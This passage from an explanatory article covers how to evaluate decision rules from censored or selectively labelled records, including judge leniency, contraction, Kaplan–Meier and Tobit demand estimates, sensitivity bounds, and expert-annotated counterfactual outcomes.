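The simulation shows that the method can produce a large estimated gain where there is none, but it does not show that the gains reported for real refugees are false. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who include designers of the original algorithm, tested those gains again in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They used the records of an American resettlement agency that had placed refugees in a way they consider close to random. Their weighted estimate counts only refugees whom the agency happened to send to the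 place the algorithm would have chosen. The table gives the estimated gains in employment, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Data | Model's own estimate | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Original study, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Updated data, different model | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

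Actual employment was about 34% in both datasets. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original result. They suggest that their models may have avoided it by pulling predictions towards the average, which would make the places with the highest predictions stand out less.

All the estimates are positive, which is some evidence that the algorithm would help. But the intervals are wide because few refugees went where the algorithm would have sent them. On the original data without pooling, the results are compatible with no gain and with a gain well above the one first reported. Nobody knows the true gain, so we can't tell from the comparison which method came closest.

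### Lenient and strict decision-makers

A lender can use its own log to test a stricter rule than the one it followed, but not a more lenient one, because it only knows whether the people it approved repaid. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student while advising a microlending company. If several people make the decisions, though, the lender can use the most lenient person's records to test rules as strict as the others'.

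Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed such a method, called *contraction*, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. For every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 later fail to appear in court. A strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to appear. To compare an algorithm with the strict judge, an analyst would

1. take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released
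2. rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk
3. remove the 20 with the highest risk, which leaves 70
4. count how many of these 70 failed to appear.

If the answer is 8, the algorithm's failure rate is 8 per 100 defendants, compared with 12 for the strict judge at the same release rate. The analyst does not have to guess any missing outcomes. It also doesn't matter if the judges noticed things that are missing from the file, because random assignment gives both judges similar defendants.

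Contraction's weak point is its assumption that the algorithm would also detain the ten defendants whom the lenient judge detained. The algorithm might rank some of them among the safest 70. The analyst can check this by having the algorithm score their files. If it would release three of them, the total number of failures could rise by three to 11, which is still below 12. If it would release five, the comparison would be inconclusive. Contraction also can't test release rates above 90%.

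D'Amour describes a newer approach, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, that combines the records of two groups of decision-makers. A court randomly decides which judges' cases come with advice from an algorithm, but a judge still makes every decision. The court then wants to know what would happen if the algorithm decided alone. Suppose that for every 100 defendants it would release 80:

| | Without advice | With advice |
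|---|---|---|
| Of these 80, released by the judge | 62 | 65 |
| Appeared in court | 58 | 55 |
| Failed to appear | 4 | 10 |
| Possible failures among all 80 | 4 to 22 | 10 to 25 |

The two groups of defendants differ only by chance, so in a large trial both ranges must hold, and the algorithm would have between 10 and 22 failures. The older method would use only the more lenient group, which gives a range of 10 to 25.

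An analyst can narrow the range further by extrapolating from differences in judges' release rates. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) studied New York City arraignments from 2008 to 2013 in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. The city assigned judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place. Judges released 72% of defendants on average, and 30% of those released missed court or were rearrested. Some judges released 85% or more, so their records lack outcomes for at most 15% of typical defendants, compared with 28% across all judges.

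The researchers then estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if a judge had released everyone. Suppose the misconduct rate among released defendants is 27% for a judge who releases 70% of defendants, 29% for one who releases 80%, and 31% for one who releases 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 33% at a release rate of 100%. But the third judge's records alone are compatible with anything from 27.9% to 37.9%, depending on how many of the tenth who were not released would have committed misconduct. If that tenth were much more dangerous than the line implies, the right answer would be closer to 37.9%. The estimate therefore depends on how the misconduct rate changes above the most lenient judge's release rate. It also assumes that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release.

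Arnold and colleagues used these estimates to correct a risk model that had been trained on released defendants. The correction reduced its mean squared error over all defendants by about 12.5%. However, the researchers used the extrapolation to estimate that error and chose the corrected model to minimise it, so the model was bound to score better. The size of the improvement is only as reliable as the extrapolation, although they found similar results with other ways of drawing the curve. They also cite earlier work on bail in which algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately than judges did and could reduce racial disparities.

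Both contraction and extrapolation need decision-makers who would treat the same case differently. A lender loses this variation if it replaces its loan officers with one model and one cut-off. It then has no records from a more lenient officer to use for contraction, and only one point for extrapolation, which is too few to determine a line. The loan officers' old records may help until the applicants change. The lender could also compare applicants from before and after a change in its cut-off, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

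### Estimating demand above the stock limit

Variation in a shop's stock is similar to variation in leniency between judges. The *Kaplan–Meier* (product-limit) estimator uses the well-stocked days to estimate what demand probably was on the others. Suppose a shop has records for 20 days, and demand is equally likely to be 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140 units. The shop stocked 90 units on ten days and 130 on the other ten, and each level of demand occurred twice at each stock level. Demand exceeded stock on six of the days with 90 units and two of the days with 130.

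At each level of demand, the estimator counts only the days that can show whether demand went higher:

| Demand | Days still counted | Days with exactly this demand | Share with higher demand | Estimated share of all days with higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 4 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 16 | 4 | 12/16 = 0.75 | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 |
| 100 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40 |
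| 120 | 4 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 |

The count drops from 16 to 6 between the second and third rows because four days had demand of exactly 80, and the six days that sold out at 90 can't show whether demand reached 100. The estimates in the last column are all correct, whereas the sales averages are too low. Average demand is 100 units, but average sales are 90 over all 20 days and 83 on the days without unmet demand.

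The table ends at 120 because the shop never stocked more than 130. The log can't show how far demand went above 130, so the estimator can't give average demand.

The estimator also assumes that stock was unrelated to demand. Suppose a supplier delivers only 90 units on each of the ten busiest days and 130 on each of the ten quietest. The busy days all sell out, so their records don't show how far demand exceeded 90. The quiet days' records show demand in full, but it peaked at 100, on two of those days. The estimator therefore puts maximum demand at 100, although demand was 120 or 140 on eight of the 20 days.

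The Tobit model, which did well in the year-long stock simulation, fits an assumed curve to the records. For a normal curve, it looks for the average μ and standard deviation σ that maximise

Σ log[φ((s − μ)/σ)/σ] + Σ log[1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)].

The first sum covers days with stock left over, where s is sales, and the second covers sold-out days, where c is stock. φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point.

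*Censored Data Forecasting* extends this to demand that changes over time and to shops that record sales by the hour but restock once a day. In one test, its forecasts were very similar to those of a standard model given the true demand, even when the daily limit fell from 140 units to 80. But the simulated demand came from the same family of models that the paper then fitted, so the assumed shape was right, which a shop can't count on with real demand.

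For example, suppose a shop never stocks more than 100 units, and its records show that demand is below 70 on 16% of days and below 100 on half of them. If demand follows a normal curve that fits both figures, it exceeds about 159 on one day in 40. A log-normal curve, which has a longer upper tail, can fit the same figures but raises that level to about 201. More records would show which curve fits better below 100, but not which is right above it, because demand could follow one curve below 100 and the other above.

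### Limiting how much hidden cases can differ

An operator that doesn't want to assume a particular shape, or the absence of unrecorded reasons, can state how wrong the assumption might be. The sensitivity bound from the stocking example works for lenders too. Suppose the share of defaults among approved applicants of some kind is p, and the odds of default among refused applicants of the same kind differ by a factor of at most Γ. The share of refused applicants who would default is then between

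p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

In the example with 100 riskier loans, p is 0.45. If Γ is 2, between 29% and 62% of the 400 refused applicants would default, so the real error is between 18.6% and 31.8%. This range is much narrower than the 7% to 47% possible without any limit, and it includes 31%, the real error if the loan officers had picked people who made a good impression.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) applies the same kind of bound to conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen share of the worst-predicted cases, such as the worst 5%. A model can have a low average error and still fail badly on a small group, and the log may leave out that group.

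To show that a log can't be used to rank two models on this measure, Mansouri imagines a log that contains a quarter of all outcomes, half of them 0 and half 1. One model always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, so both are wrong on half of the recorded cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the first model is wrong on 12.5% of all cases, so its average error over its worst half is 25%. The second model's average error over its worst half is 100%. If every hidden outcome is 1, the two figures swap.

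The paper tested its bounds on 53,367 loans with known outcomes from LendingClub, an American online lender. It hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways. Each time, defaults and repayments had different chances of being hidden, and the correct Γ was 3. It then compared three models in pairs, using the bounds to decide which model in each pair had the lower CVaR.

For the worst 5% of cases, with Γ set to 3, the bounds ranked 37 of the 60 pairs, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. With Γ set to 1, which assumes no unrecorded reasons, the method ranked all 120 pairs across two definitions of the worst cases and got 16 wrong.

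Even with the correct Γ, the estimated ranges contained the true CVaR in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials for each model, because they ignored sampling error. When widened to allow for sampling error, they contained it in 19 or 20. Mansouri knew the correct Γ because he had hidden the outcomes himself, but a real lender would not know it.

Sensitivity bounds don't solve the problem of missing overlap either. Mansouri also analysed all 390,644 applications that LendingClub received in 2012. Nearly half of them (180,903) had recorded credit scores below 660, and LendingClub gave none of these applicants a loan. They have no observed default rate for Γ to multiply, so Mansouri extrapolated from a model fitted to issued loans. With those estimates and Γ set to 1, the model that looked best on issued loans had the highest CVaR of the three over all applicants. This is a good reason to doubt the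 ranking from issued loans, but it doesn't establish the correct ranking.

### Evidence from outside the log

Experts can sometimes judge what would have happened in cases where the outcome was never observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* covers 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. In 1,429 cases, doctors withdrew life support or the patient died of another complication, so nobody could observe whether the patient would have recovered. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery with continued treatment.

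The study compared versions of a neural network that gave the experts' estimates different weights in training. The AUROC and Brier score below come from patients with known outcomes. The last column is the average distance between the network's predictions and the experts' estimates for the other patients.

| Use of experts' estimates in training | AUROC | Brier score | Distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
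| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

On the patients whose outcomes were hidden, the first of the three versions typically differed from the experts by 41 percentage points. It had learned from patients of whom 68% recovered, and it gave much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. An operator looking only at the AUROC would miss this and think the three versions equally good.

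The third version agreed with the experts but still predicted poorly. Its Brier score of 0.407 is worse than the 0.218 it would get by giving every patient a 68% chance of recovery, because it predicted low chances even for many patients who recovered. The experts could also be wrong, since they belong to the same profession as the doctors who decided when to stop treatment. If doctors are generally too pessimistic, the experts may share that bias, and the hidden outcomes can't be used to correct it. The study therefore treats their estimates as informed opinion, not as outcomes.

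De-Arteaga and colleagues use experts' decisions instead of their opinions. They treat the decision as the outcome for any kind of case where experts almost always decide the same way. They tried this with records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff investigate only some calls. They used the first report about each of 47,305 children. If the estimated chance of an investigation was below 5%, they assumed that the child would not have been placed in care.

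On the real data, this made little difference, because staff confidently dismissed few calls. The researchers then altered the data so that staff dismissed many more calls, always correctly. A model trained only on investigated calls now did badly on the dismissed ones, and only the test with the added cases revealed this. The method fails if the experts share a prejudice. It is also circular for an automated lender whose model refuses the same kinds of people every time, because treating those refusals as defaults assumes that the model is right.

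Other organisations may hold the missing outcomes. Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that could link its records to those of other hospitals to trace patients who later went elsewhere for treatment. In the loan experiment, looking up the most informative 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty that the bound left for one fixed model, compared with 16% when the same number were chosen at random. A lender could check whether the people it refused repaid loans from other lenders. But this covers only people whom another lender accepted, and their loans may have had different terms.

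A shop's website might record searches for strawberries after they sell out. If ten searches normally lead to four sales, 50 searches after a sell-out suggest unmet demand of about 20 units. This assumes that people search the same way when strawberries are sold out, but someone who can't find them may search several times.

Complaints can reveal a fraud filter's mistakes. If staff confirm that 100 complaints about blocked payments came from honest customers, the filter wrongly blocked at least 100 payments. The total could be far higher, because many customers will pay another way instead of complaining. Surveys can reach people who don't complain, but a refused loan applicant who later defaulted with another lender is probably less likely to reply than one who repaid.

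### Can these checks replace randomisation?

Bastani and colleagues argue that nobody should use a model's predictions alone to evaluate decisions. They show that doing so can produce false gains even when the model is accurate, past decisions were random, the type of model is flexible enough and the evaluation uses separate data. Their gold standard is inverse-probability weighting on data from random decisions, which an analyst can combine with predictions in a doubly robust estimate.

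Other researchers are more optimistic about existing records. Bansak and colleagues got similar results from several methods without running a new experiment, and Arnold and colleagues suggest using their approach for lending, medical diagnosis and foster care. Existing records can also cover decisions that would be wrong to randomise, and they often include many more cases than a holdout could provide.

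The two sides differ less than it may seem, because the optimists also rely on chance. The resettlement agency placed refugees without regard to their job prospects, and New York assigned judges almost at random. A model that applies a fixed cut-off to everyone leaves no such chance variation in its log, so these successes are not evidence that a correction would work there. An operator could preserve some variation by sending a share of cases to randomly assigned human decision-makers. People may accept this more readily than a lottery for the decision itself.

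An operator can also combine randomisation with correction. Because the operator set the propensities, a doubly robust estimate is unbiased even if its predictions are poor, provided the predictions come from a model fitted to separate data. If the predictions are good, the margin of error is smaller than with weighting alone.

If a computer picked the lender's 100 riskier loans at random, the real error is between about 20% and 30%, with 95% confidence. If loan officers picked them, the lender needs a value for Γ, and a value of 2 gives a range of 18.6% to 31.8% before any allowance for sampling error. To get a range as narrow as the one from random selection, the lender would have to assume that Γ is no more than about 1.7, which it can't check from its log.
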